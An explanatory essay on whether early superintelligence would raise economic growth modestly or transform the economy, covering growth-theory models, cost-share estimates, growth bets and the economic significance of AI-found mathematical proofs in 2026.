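# Would early superintelligence multiply economic growth or transform the world at once?

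## What does it mean to call superintelligence a growth multiplier?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that outperforms people at intellectual work in general, not just at a single task such as chess. Economists and AI developers disagree about how the first such systems would affect the economy. Some expect them to transform it within months or a few years. Others expect them to act as a multiplier, raising economic output or its growth rate by some factor, with the gain limited because factories, hospitals and building sites would keep working much as before.

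Published estimates of economic growth with AI vary widely. *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (Harford, 2025) compares three. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI might add about 0.1 percentage points to yearly growth over the next few years, the investment manager ARK Invest considers growth of 7% a year plausible, and the think-tank Epoch AI has suggested that growth could exceed 20% a year once certain preconditions hold. People who build AI often give higher figures than ARK. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) cites Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, on growth of 10–15% a year. It also cites Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which the economists Moll and Imas read as growth of 100% a year.

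This spread comes partly from real disagreement about machines and economies and partly from differences in wording. "Growth multiplier" has at least three meanings, and "transformation" is often used without a number.

### Good's explosion, and a more modest machine

The expectation of sudden change goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and far more economical successor. An "explosive development in science" would follow, far faster than any before it, with medicine making giant strides every month. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He accepted that machines might instead hit a ceiling and remain useful mainly for tasks such as retrieving information and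 translating. He bet against this, but thought that even those machines would almost certainly transform research and trading.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) argued that a machine able to far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person could also design better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. In a passage quoted on organism.earth, Good forecast that this would more probably than not begin within the twentieth century and would "transform society in an unimaginable way".

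Good does not explain in those lines how intelligence would produce bread, houses or medicines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later restated Good's argument in terms closer to economics, as a question about growth rates when a mind reinvests its cognitive ability. His version still leaves open how much the rest of the economy would gain, and how soon.

Good's machine is also far ahead of everyone, but the first systems to overtake people would presumably be weaker. *Early superintelligence* means AI that exceeds skilled people at most intellectual tasks but is still held back by data, experiments, hardware and institutions. Steve Newman describes a similar idea in Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*: AI that has just started to outdo people, by a modest margin, at nearly all economically valuable work. Newman's definition also covers physical work, which the definition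 here leaves out.

Newman argues that even a modest lead could matter, because skill compounds across the layers of a complicated job. A programmer whose plan has twice as many steps as necessary, and who takes twice as long over each step, needs four times as long. In AI development itself, he could not tell whether a superintelligent system would be three or a thousand times as productive as people. But he also lists work that intelligence does not speed up. An assembly-line worker can move no faster than the line, a crane operator is limited by the crane, and a researcher who wants to train a cutting-edge model has to wait for the hardware. A million Einsteins on one project would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for experimental results. He therefore expected a messy period lasting years, if not decades. His remarks on what language models could not do were written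 in the time of GPT-4 and are out of date, but his point about physical limits such as the crane's still holds.

### The economic quantities, in a bakery

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything a country produces for final use in a year. A loaf that a family buys counts, but the flour in it isn't counted separately. *Real* GDP is adjusted for inflation. The growth rate is the percentage by which real GDP, often per person, rises from one year to the next. A bakery that goes from 1,000 loaves a day to 1,020 a year later has grown by 2%. According to *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), improvements in technology have made workers in the developed world about 2% more productive each year since the Industrial Revolution.

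A production function is an equation that relates the amounts of inputs to the amount of output. In a bakery, the output is loaves and the inputs are ovens, which economists call capital, and bakers' hours, which they call labour. If a better baking schedule lets the same ovens and bakers' hours produce more loaves, total factor productivity (TFP) has risen. TFP is the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour do not explain.

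A cost share is the fraction of spending that goes to one input, task or industry. If flour makes up a tenth of the cost of a loaf, free flour would make bread about a tenth cheaper, and further improvements in milling could not lower the cost any more.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of their quantities changes when the ratio of their prices changes by 1%. It is high for butter and margarine but close to zero for flour and yeast, because no amount of yeast can replace flour. If σ is 1 and an input gets cheaper, buyers purchase just enough more of it to keep its share of spending the same. If σ is below 1, every input is essential, and an input that gets cheaper takes a smaller share of spending while those that stay scarce take a larger one.

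### One word, three multipliers

Suppose AI raises a country's output by 20% and then adds nothing more. This is a *level effect*, in which output stays higher but growth returns to its earlier rate. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the light bulb. Productivity grew faster while bulbs spread, and the boost faded once the market was full. While a level effect is under way, it is easy to mistake for a lasting rise in growth. A 20% gain that takes ten years to arrive adds about 1.8 percentage points to growth in each of those years, and nothing afterward. Over twenty years, the same gain adds about 0.9 points a year.

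A *growth effect* permanently multiplies the growth rate, say from 2% a year to 4%. The economy then doubles every 18 years instead of every 35. After 35 years it is about four times its starting size, while the slower economy has only doubled, and the gap keeps widening. People disagree about whether to call this transformative. An earlier version of Trammell and Korinek's survey, posted online as *Economic growth under transformative AI*, mentions forecasters who called a doubling of growth rates in developed countries "a transformative effect on growth". Other writers reserve such language for a tenfold rise.

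The *accumulation multiplier* is a piece of growth theory, and it explains how a small technical gain turns into a larger gain in output. (The Keynesian multiplier, which relates extra government spending to extra output in a slump, is something else.) Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, start from an economy made up of many tasks. People do some of them; machines do the others. If firms assign workers and machines sensibly, the whole economy obeys

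Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K capital, L labour and A total factor productivity. The exponent α is the share of tasks that capital does, each task weighted by its importance.

Now let A grow at a rate g. Better technology raises output per worker by g directly. Part of the additional output goes into new machines, which raise output again, in proportion to α, and part of that gain also goes into machines. If the economy invests a constant fraction of its output, capital in the long run grows as fast as output does. Calling the growth rate of output per worker g_y, this gives g_y = g + α · g_y, and therefore

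g_y = g / (1 − α).

With g at 1.3% a year, the formula gives the following long-run rates.

| Share of tasks done by capital (α) | Multiplier 1/(1 − α) | Growth per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.5 | about 2% | 36 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 2.6% | 27 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 6.5% | 11 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 13% | 6 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 26% | 3 |

The top row resembles a rich country today. The bottom row is close to what economists call *explosive growth*, in which output grows about ten times faster than now, often put at 30% a year. The same equation gives a mild multiplier or an explosion depending only on α. Growth rises more steeply as α increases, so going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds more to growth than going from 1/3 to 0.8, and as α nears 1 the rate has no limit. Trammell and Korinek reach the same expression for an economy in which machines can do all human work and only land and other natural resources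 stay fixed. If those resources have a 5% share, capital's share goes from 33% to 95%, and growth rises more than tenfold.

The formula gives the growth rate an economy settles at after its capital has caught up, but not how long that takes. It also assumes σ = 1 across tasks, so that a task keeps its share of spending however cheap machines make it. If σ is below 1, spending shifts towards the weak links, the essential tasks that improve slowly, and automating half of all tasks does not bring capital's share to one half. The simple formula also fits history poorly. Aghion and colleagues point out that automation has gone on since the industrial revolution, so growth and the capital share should both have risen, yet in the United States both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century.

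### Hanson's two regimes

The economist Robin Hanson had already quantified a similar mechanism in his 2001 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. His production function has three inputs: labour with a weight of 0.25, computers with a weight of 0.02, and all other capital with a weight of 0.5. The population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1% a year, and the price of computers halves every two years. While machines cannot do human jobs, world output grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Once machines can do any job and are cheap enough to be worth building, output grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months.

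The jump has two causes. The inputs that investment can add to now have a combined weight of 0.77 instead of 0.52, which raises the accumulation multiplier from about 2.1 to 4.3. The amount being multiplied, which is the yearly contribution of technology, population and cheaper hardware, rises even more, from about 2.1% to 10.4%. It rises because the rapid fall in computer prices used to affect only a small part of production, with a weight of 0.02, and now affects labour as well, which brings the weight to 0.27.

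The result is therefore sensitive to how fast computer prices fall. If they halved every four years instead of every two, the same equation would give growth of about 25%. Growth is also slower if some jobs stay exclusively human. In Hanson's example, where labour keeps a weight of 0.05, the doubling time lengthens from 18 months to 27. He also assumes that new capital is ready for use at once and never wears out, which raises the growth estimate, but that technology improves at a fixed pace with no help from the machines, which lowers it. When he drops that last restriction, growth can accelerate without end.

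This model includes both of today's expectations as successive phases of one economy. When computers do few jobs, they complement people and barely affect growth. When they do most jobs, growth is ten times faster. Hanson saw no special date on which anyone "invents" machine intelligence, since computers take over jobs as they become cheap enough. He did mention his earlier projection from historical trends of when the economy would start doubling every one to two years. Its median was around 2025, with large uncertainties. In September 2026, Moll and Imas still took current growth to be about 2% a year.

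### What would count as immediate transformation?

Moll and Imas recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the yearly growth rate that requires. Becoming twice as rich takes only 4.7% a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6% a year, and another 15 years at that rate would make people a hundred times as rich. If growth stays at 2% for the first five years, doubling by year 15 requires about 6% a year over the remaining ten, and a tenfold rise requires about 25%.

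They consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5%, at least double the present rate, as a more reasonable baseline, though they say this is not a forecast. So even these people, who argue against an explosion, describe a growth effect that is large by the standards of the last century.

To be testable, a claim of "immediate transformation" must also state how large the change is, how fast it comes and which statistic will show it. For size, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a year in which world output exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing with the earlier peak excludes rebounds from disasters, when an economy can grow very fast without becoming richer than it was before.

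*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets a lower threshold and an earlier date. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if, in any quarter through 2033, official figures show US real GDP per person at least 15% above the highest quarterly figure recorded up to a year earlier. Otherwise, Moll and one partner win. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so both sides break even if the chance of such growth is 20%. Only humans count in "per person", in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population.

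Growth of fifteen per cent in a year has precedent. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu notes that double-digit growth has occurred many times in countries catching up with richer ones. Those countries could copy techniques from elsewhere, while the United States would mostly have to invent its own.

Statistics other than GDP could also be used. *Explosive Growth Bet*, on Bet On It, gives the terms of another bet, between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, which runs to 2043 and counts either world output or world energy consumption rising above 130% of its previous yearly peak. Energy use would reflect a vast build-out of machines even if price statistics handled new products badly, but it would not reflect a revolution in medicine.

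These bets have fixed end dates, so the sceptics can win simply because capable AI came late, which would not show how an economy responds to it. A level effect could also trigger the American bet, since a one-time gain of 13% within a single year would be enough on top of ordinary growth of 2%. A better test of whether early superintelligence transforms the economy at once would start when AI first exceeds skilled people at most intellectual tasks and allow a few years for the effect to appear. It would also require growth of 30% for several years in a row, so that a single jump in the level of output would not count as explosive growth.

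## How much richer would the economy be if software, mathematics and creative work cost nothing?

A first estimate needs two numbers for each kind of work: its share of spending, and σ, which measures how easily other things can replace it. In the United States, software makes up about 2% of GDP and arts and culture 4.2%, while the pay of all the country's mathematicians is too small to show up in a national total. If all three became free tomorrow and nothing else adjusted, the country would be about 3% to 7% richer at the values of σ that recent studies use. Cognitive work as a whole is a much larger share of the economy, and the gain from making it free depends heavily on what the people who used to do it do next.

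### Cost share times improvement

The usual starting point is Hulten's theorem. Suppose a country spends 2% of its GDP on software, and its programmers become 10% more productive. The same software now takes about a tenth less work, which frees roughly 0.2% of the country's resources and raises output by about the same amount. This first-order effect is software's share of GDP multiplied by the productivity gain.

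The gain from a small improvement depends only on its size and on the improved work's share of total costs. It doesn't matter which industries buy the software or where the spare programmers go, because firms in a competitive economy have already placed workers so that the last hour of work is worth about the same everywhere, and moving a few of them adds almost nothing. A large improvement also changes the cost share. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1, the share shrinks as the work gets cheaper, and each further improvement is worth less than the one before.

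### Two estimates from one formula

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025, first circulated in 2024) applies a version of the theorem to AI, using the fraction of tasks that AI affects and the average saving on those tasks. In a 2024 commentary for Fortune, Acemoglu estimated that AI would meaningfully affect about 4.6% of US tasks within a decade and save businesses about 14% on them. Those figures imply that AI would raise TFP by 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.06% a year.

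Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept the formula and changed the inputs.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of exposed tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs on those tasks | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI will add 0.68 points of growth a year, and Acemoglu estimates 0.07. The tenfold gap comes from three inputs, each of which differs by a factor of between 1.5 and 3. Acemoglu puts the share of tasks exposed to AI at 20%, based on a study of individual tasks, while Aghion and Bunel put it at 60%, based on a study of the abilities jobs require. Acemoglu assumes that AI is worth using in 23% of the exposed tasks, an estimate for computer vision at the prices of the time. Aghion and Bunel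 let computing costs fall by 22% a year, which raises that share to half within a decade. Their figure for savings is also higher because they include an experiment in which programmers gained 56%, which Acemoglu left out because its task was so narrow.

Using the lowest and highest inputs they found in the literature, Aghion and Bunel estimated that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points to annual growth. They also made cruder estimates from past technologies. AI would add 1.3 points a year if it repeated what electricity did for Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 if it repeated the American computer boom of the late 1990s. They expect the boost to end once the whole economy has adopted AI, so they too are describing a level effect.

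Acemoglu has barely changed his estimate since. In June 2026, Lichtenberg's *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* put it at roughly 0.55% over the decade. Several later estimates are closer to Aghion and Bunel's. SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* describes a sector-by-sector version of Acemoglu's method, which yields 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year in countries such as the United States and Britain. According to the blog post *AI Economics* (2026), Anthropic applied the same framework to records of how people use its Claude models and arrived at 0.7 to 1.8 points. Anthropic's estimate deserves some caution, because people use a chatbot most where it helps them most.

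Korinek, Jones and colleagues set out three scenarios, without assigning probabilities, in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a September 2026 working paper from the Anthropic Institute. In the mildest, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than without AI, which they describe as slightly above Acemoglu's estimate. In the middle scenario it is 8.3% higher, and they place Aghion and Bunel's estimate near that.

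National statistics can't yet settle the matter. An extra 0.07 points a year would be too small to distinguish from ordinary data revisions, and even an extra 0.7 would take years to distinguish from a cyclical upswing. In March 2026, however, Alex Imas thought newly revised figures were starting to show gains from AI, as he wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*

Both 2024 estimates concern AI that helps with some tasks and cuts the labour costs of those tasks by 27% (Acemoglu) or 40% (Aghion and Bunel). Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that for huge gains from automation "we really, really need something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at all kinds of tasks). His low figure therefore rests on a judgement that such AI is not close. An estimate for early superintelligence would need much larger inputs.

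### When a task becomes infinitely productive

The largest possible input is infinity. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a preliminary draft by two Stanford economists, work out what happens when machines do some fixed set of tasks with unlimited productivity. They divide the economy into the tasks that become free, with output F, and the rest, with output R. Total output Y follows

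Y^((σ−1)/σ) = a · R^((σ−1)/σ) + b · F^((σ−1)/σ)

where a and b are fixed weights. In a competitive market, each term on the right, as a fraction of the whole, equals that group's cost share. So before the change the second term makes up a fraction s of the total, and the first makes up 1 − s.

Now let F grow without limit. If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the term with F shrinks to zero. The right-hand side falls to 1 − s of its old value, while the term with R stays where it was. Solving for output gives

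new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

At σ = 0.5 the outer exponent is 1, and when the cost share s is small, the gain roughly equals s. Software is about 2% of GDP, so free software would add about 2%. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, told a Stanford audience in May that with infinite software "we'd be just 2% richer". The 2% share may be somewhat low. Jones and Tonetti support it with the size of the publishing industry, which includes software publishers but not the programmers whom banks and car makers employ directly. If the share were 4%, the gain would be about 4%.

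The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Arts and Cultural Production Satellite Account, U.S. and States, 2023* (2025) puts arts and cultural production at 4.2% of GDP, or $1.17 trillion. This is a generous measure of creative work because it covers 35 industry groups, both commercial and nonprofit, according to the National Endowment for the Arts' *Arts and Cultural Industries Grew at Twice the Rate*. AI that writes, draws and composes for nothing would make only part of that activity free.

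Mathematicians' pay is a tiny share of the US economy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005* counted 2,930 mathematicians in the United States, and Wagedex, a site that republishes official pay data, gives their mean pay in May 2025 as $129,260. If the profession is still about that size, it earns some $380 million a year. The Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives 155 million jobs with mean pay of $69,770, for a national wage bill of about $10.8 trillion. Mathematicians earn about one dollar in every 29,000 of that, or roughly a thousandth of one per cent of GDP. The count leaves out professors, whom the Bureau classes as teachers, and everyone who does mathematics under another job title, but even if including them made the total a hundred times larger, it would be only 0.14% of GDP.

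For cognitive work as a whole, meaning anything a remote worker with a computer could do, Jones and Tonetti take labour's share of GDP to be about two thirds and suppose that machines take over half of that with infinite productivity. The automated share of GDP is then s = 1/3. This is the case closest to early superintelligence. The table shows the rise in GDP for each case.

| Work that becomes free | Cost share | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
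|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.004% |
| Software | 2% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Arts and culture | 4.2% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 4.4% | 14% |
| All three together | 6.2% | 2.2% | 2.8% | 6.6% | 21% |
| All cognitive labour | 33% | 14% | 19% | 50% | 238% |

(For cognitive labour at σ = 0.3, Jones and Tonetti print 18%, but their formula gives 19%.)

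The last row shows how much the result depends on σ. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, based on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, whose estimates run from about 0.3 to 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper bounds because the studies also include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and note that published estimates range from below one to above one. At σ = 1 the formula breaks down, and a single free task would make output infinite. Free software wouldn't produce unlimited bread, so a value below 1 is much more natural for changes this extreme. The value need not be the same for every kind of work, though, since an evening of free films can replace a restaurant meal but code can't replace steel.

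### Doubling, and then stopping

Early superintelligence would make people's work cheaper and faster, but only by a finite amount. Suppose it doubles productivity in a fifth of the economy. *From AI boom to economic bust*, an October 2026 commentary in The Korea Times, considers this case for manufacturing, law and banking, and concludes that total output would rise by "only 20 percent".

Even that estimate is generous, because it simply adds up the outputs of different industries: 80 units stay as they were, 20 become 40, and the total is 120. Twice as many contracts and bank transfers are worth less than double when the buildings and meals that go with them have not increased. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two groups of outputs, is 1, total output rises by a factor of 2^0.2, or 15%. If σ is 0.5, the factor is 1/(0.8 + 0.2/2), a rise of 11%.

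By the same calculation, with σ = 0.5, a tenfold improvement in that fifth of the economy adds 22% to GDP, and an infinite improvement adds 25%. The first doubling gives nearly half of the maximum gain. If we count only these direct effects, the difference in GDP between having AI that is modestly better than people and AI that is incomparably better would be much smaller than the gap in ability suggests.

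All of these gains are one-time increases in the level of output. Spread evenly over ten years, the 19% gain from free cognitive labour would raise annual growth from 2% to about 3.8%, after which growth would return to 2%. If the whole gain came in three years, growth would be about 8% a year, faster than any rich country is used to but far below the 30% a year of explosive growth.

### What happened when computing became cheap

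Computing is the best test of this arithmetic so far, because it is already almost free by the standards of fifty years ago. Jones notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet people are not 100 million times more productive, because they still have to decide which calculations to run.

The share of income that goes to computers is more informative than the number of transistors. If σ were above 1, falling prices would lead people to buy so much more computing that its share of income would grow. Jones and Tonetti find that in US private business the share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com years of the late 1990s, and has since dropped to 3.0%. The fall is stronger evidence against σ being above 1 because computers took on many new jobs in those years, which by itself would have raised the share. The temporary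 rise in the 1990s shows that new uses can outweigh falling prices for a while.

Computers could have contributed a lot to past growth even though the figure is only 3%. If an input with a 3% share gets 20% cheaper every year, the gain under Hulten's theorem is about 0.6 points a year while the share holds, which adds up to a lot over decades. The cost share measures the value of the next improvement, and earlier gains are already in GDP. Infinite computing power today would add about 3% at σ = 0.5. The same reasoning applies to software, whose share is low partly because copying a program has always been cheap.

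### The people who used to do the work

The infinite-automation formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so it effectively assumes that the workers who used to do the free tasks stop working. This hardly matters for software, but for cognitive labour it idles workers who earn half of all pay.

In Jones and Tonetti's equation, the gain in output is larger if displaced workers find other work. Suppose they all move to the remaining jobs and do them as well as the people already there, doubling the labour in those jobs, while the amount of capital stays the same. The gain then rises from 19% to 48% at σ = 0.3, and from 50% to 100% at σ = 0.5. If firms also invest until the amount of capital doubles, the gain reaches 138% at σ = 0.3 and 200% at σ = 0.5. An economy that makes all cognitive work free and then fully adjusts could therefore be two or three times as rich as before, even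 if its other tasks never improve.

That is an upper range, and the economy would take time to reach it. Software engineers do not easily become electricians, as Korinek and colleagues point out, and in their model many displaced workers spend time unemployed. Capital also adjusts slowly, so for some years much of the gain goes to the owners of existing machines. Yet in their most extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP is 32% higher than it would otherwise have been, with growth reaching 15% a year. The 32% gain is larger than the 19% that Jones and Tonetti's formula gives for making twice as much cognitive work entirely free. Part of the difference comes from a higher σ, 0.5 instead of 0.3, and part from workers changing jobs and capital growing. Charles Jones is an author of both papers, so the difference reflects their assumptions rather than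 rival schools of thought.

### Things that have no cost share yet

A product that nobody makes yet, such as the smartphone in 1980, has a cost share of zero, so the formula gives no gain from an infinite supply of it. Acemoglu thinks AI is more likely to produce large gains by letting workers do things they could not do before than by speeding up old tasks. He gave Lichtenberg the example of the podcast, which massively expanded the demand for news.

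Jones and Tonetti's model keeps the list of tasks fixed and treats an invention as a new way of doing an old task, as when farmers tilled the soil first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. This works well for farming but less well for a medicine against a disease that nobody could treat, unless one counts "curing the sick" as a task that people have always performed with very low productivity. Jones and Tonetti also point out that if every task is essential, adding a new one can lower output because it can hold up the rest. They leave a fuller treatment of new products to future work.

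The other large omission is research, since Aghion and Bunel estimate only the effects on producing goods and services. They say that automating the production of ideas could permanently raise the growth rate, but consider the amount hard to quantify. Korinek and colleagues include this effect and find that it adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030 in every scenario, because research still has to wait for physical work such as experiments. They think this is probably a lower bound, because their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

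The omission matters most for mathematics. Hulten's theorem measures the worth of something by what buyers pay for it, but anyone can use a published theorem without paying the person who proved it. Aghion and Bunel mention calculus, which in the seventeenth century made it possible to work out the motion of projectiles and planets. Mathematicians' wages at the time would have given no indication of its value.

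## What follows when AI outdoes people at mathematics?

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers thin out along the number line, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. AI now does mathematics that the best mathematicians had long failed to do, so the field offers an early look at what superintelligence might do for an economy. So far, the effect on economic output is hard to find. That may be because theorems often take decades to become useful, or because extra intelligence helps less in other kinds of work than it does in mathematics.

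### A year of theorems

On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs in a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) count this result as part of a watershed. On 19 July, Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and said he had discovered it using Claude Fable 5. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that compute a new point in space from an old one using only addition and multiplication. According to the conjecture, if such a map changes volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, a map of the same kind can undo it. An explicit counterexample is unusually easy to check, because anyone with algebra software can compute the volume factor and confirm that two different points land in the same place.

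On 1 August, OpenAI published ten more results with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument, so nobody has to trust the model. But a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the real problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted. None of the ten had been peer reviewed at the time.

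The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving any of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which is whether a fluid that starts out smoothly can, according to these equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official wording of the problem allows. OpenAI's researchers gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of AI agents, and agents in the same group could message each other. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution and passed useful ideas between groups. The successful group had around 10,000 agents running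 at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that this problem had been solved. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a stronger result, in which no outside force acts on the fluid. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside the team had checked it yet. The proof depends on a numerical certificate that the two had not yet released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

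The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which runs to 17 million lines of Lean, has been checked much more thoroughly. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he recompiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and ran a second, independently written checker, all without errors. The organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed Rubinstein's checks.

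The pace surprised experts. Howlett reported on 12 August, in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, that Claude had made progress on a related question but could not prove the hypothesis itself. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. But people may not have been far behind. Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI, has a rival 900-page draft that mathematicians are still examining.

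### What a solution costs

It is hard to tell from announcements how often AI succeeds. In a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom quote, Tao objected that companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the cost and the amount of human help. It can also be unclear how much of a solution already existed. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found solutions in the existing literature. OpenAI said that the ten results of August 2026 cost less than $2,000 each, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it did not say how many problems it had spent that much on without success. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged failures on other major problems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, but the company has not disclosed how many.

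Epoch AI and Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, designed a test that records failures as well as successes. Bloom picked 68 problems that were still open in August 2026 and whose solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, and must produce a proof or disproof in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets, which brought Astra's total to five.

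| Effort | Solved | Total cost | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, fixed budget | 2 | about $20,000 | about $10,000 |
| Epoch AI, all attempts | 5 | over $220,000 | over $44,000 |
| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes | 1 | about $15 million | about $15 million |

The figure in the last row comes from The Guardian, as repeated in Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. Epoch AI's successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, so nearly all the money was spent on failed attempts. Even so, the $44,000 spent on a result that specialists had sought for decades is about four months of an American mathematician's average pay. The Navier–Stokes proof cost as much as 116 years of that pay.

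The test may understate mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be harder than finding it. OpenAI's unit distance proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version needed 1.2 million lines, mostly to derive a known result that Lean's library lacked. The figure of two solutions out of 68 was also soon out of date. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the problems as solved by someone, many of them in a single release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI that month.

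### From a theorem to a product

Because mathematicians' pay is a tiny share of GDP, any large economic gain has to come from people who use theorems without paying for them.

People sometimes put new mathematics to use quickly. George Dantzig devised the simplex method, a way of finding the best plan under many constraints, in 1947, and oil refiners were using such methods to blend fuel by the early 1950s. Other mathematics goes unused for much longer. Leonhard Euler published the theorem behind RSA encryption in 1763, and RSA followed in 1977. In 1917, Johann Radon showed how to reconstruct the inside of an object from measurements taken through it, but hospitals did not have CT scanners until the 1970s. Allan Cormack, who shared a Nobel Prize for the scanner, had to work out the mathematics again because he did not know of Radon's paper. More theorems in 1920 would not have led to the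 scanner much sooner, because it also needed computers and good X-ray detectors.

The year's two most famous results have no obvious use. Engineers and weather forecasters rely on the Navier–Stokes equations, but they solve them approximately on computers and will continue to do so. The prize problem itself "has no clear practical value", according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reported no immediate practical applications for the Riemann result, although that result confirms many theorems that mathematicians had proved only by assuming the hypothesis.

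One of those theorems shows why such a confirmation can have so little commercial value. In 1976, Gary Miller published a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which encryption software needs to do. His test was certain to be right only if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis held, and Alpöge's proof covers that form. But Michael Rabin soon produced a version that picks numbers at random, does not depend on the hypothesis and can make the chance of error as small as anyone likes. Programmers have used it for decades, so they did not need the proof.

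Results in cryptography can matter sooner. Willison noted that shortly before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic reported that Claude had discovered cryptographic weaknesses using $100,000 of computing. One of OpenAI's ten results bears on lattice cryptography, the basis of new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. An attacker could use a serious weakness at once, but the economic effect is mostly the cost to companies of replacing whatever is no longer safe. Finding the weakness before an attacker does avoids a loss but doesn't add to ordinary output.

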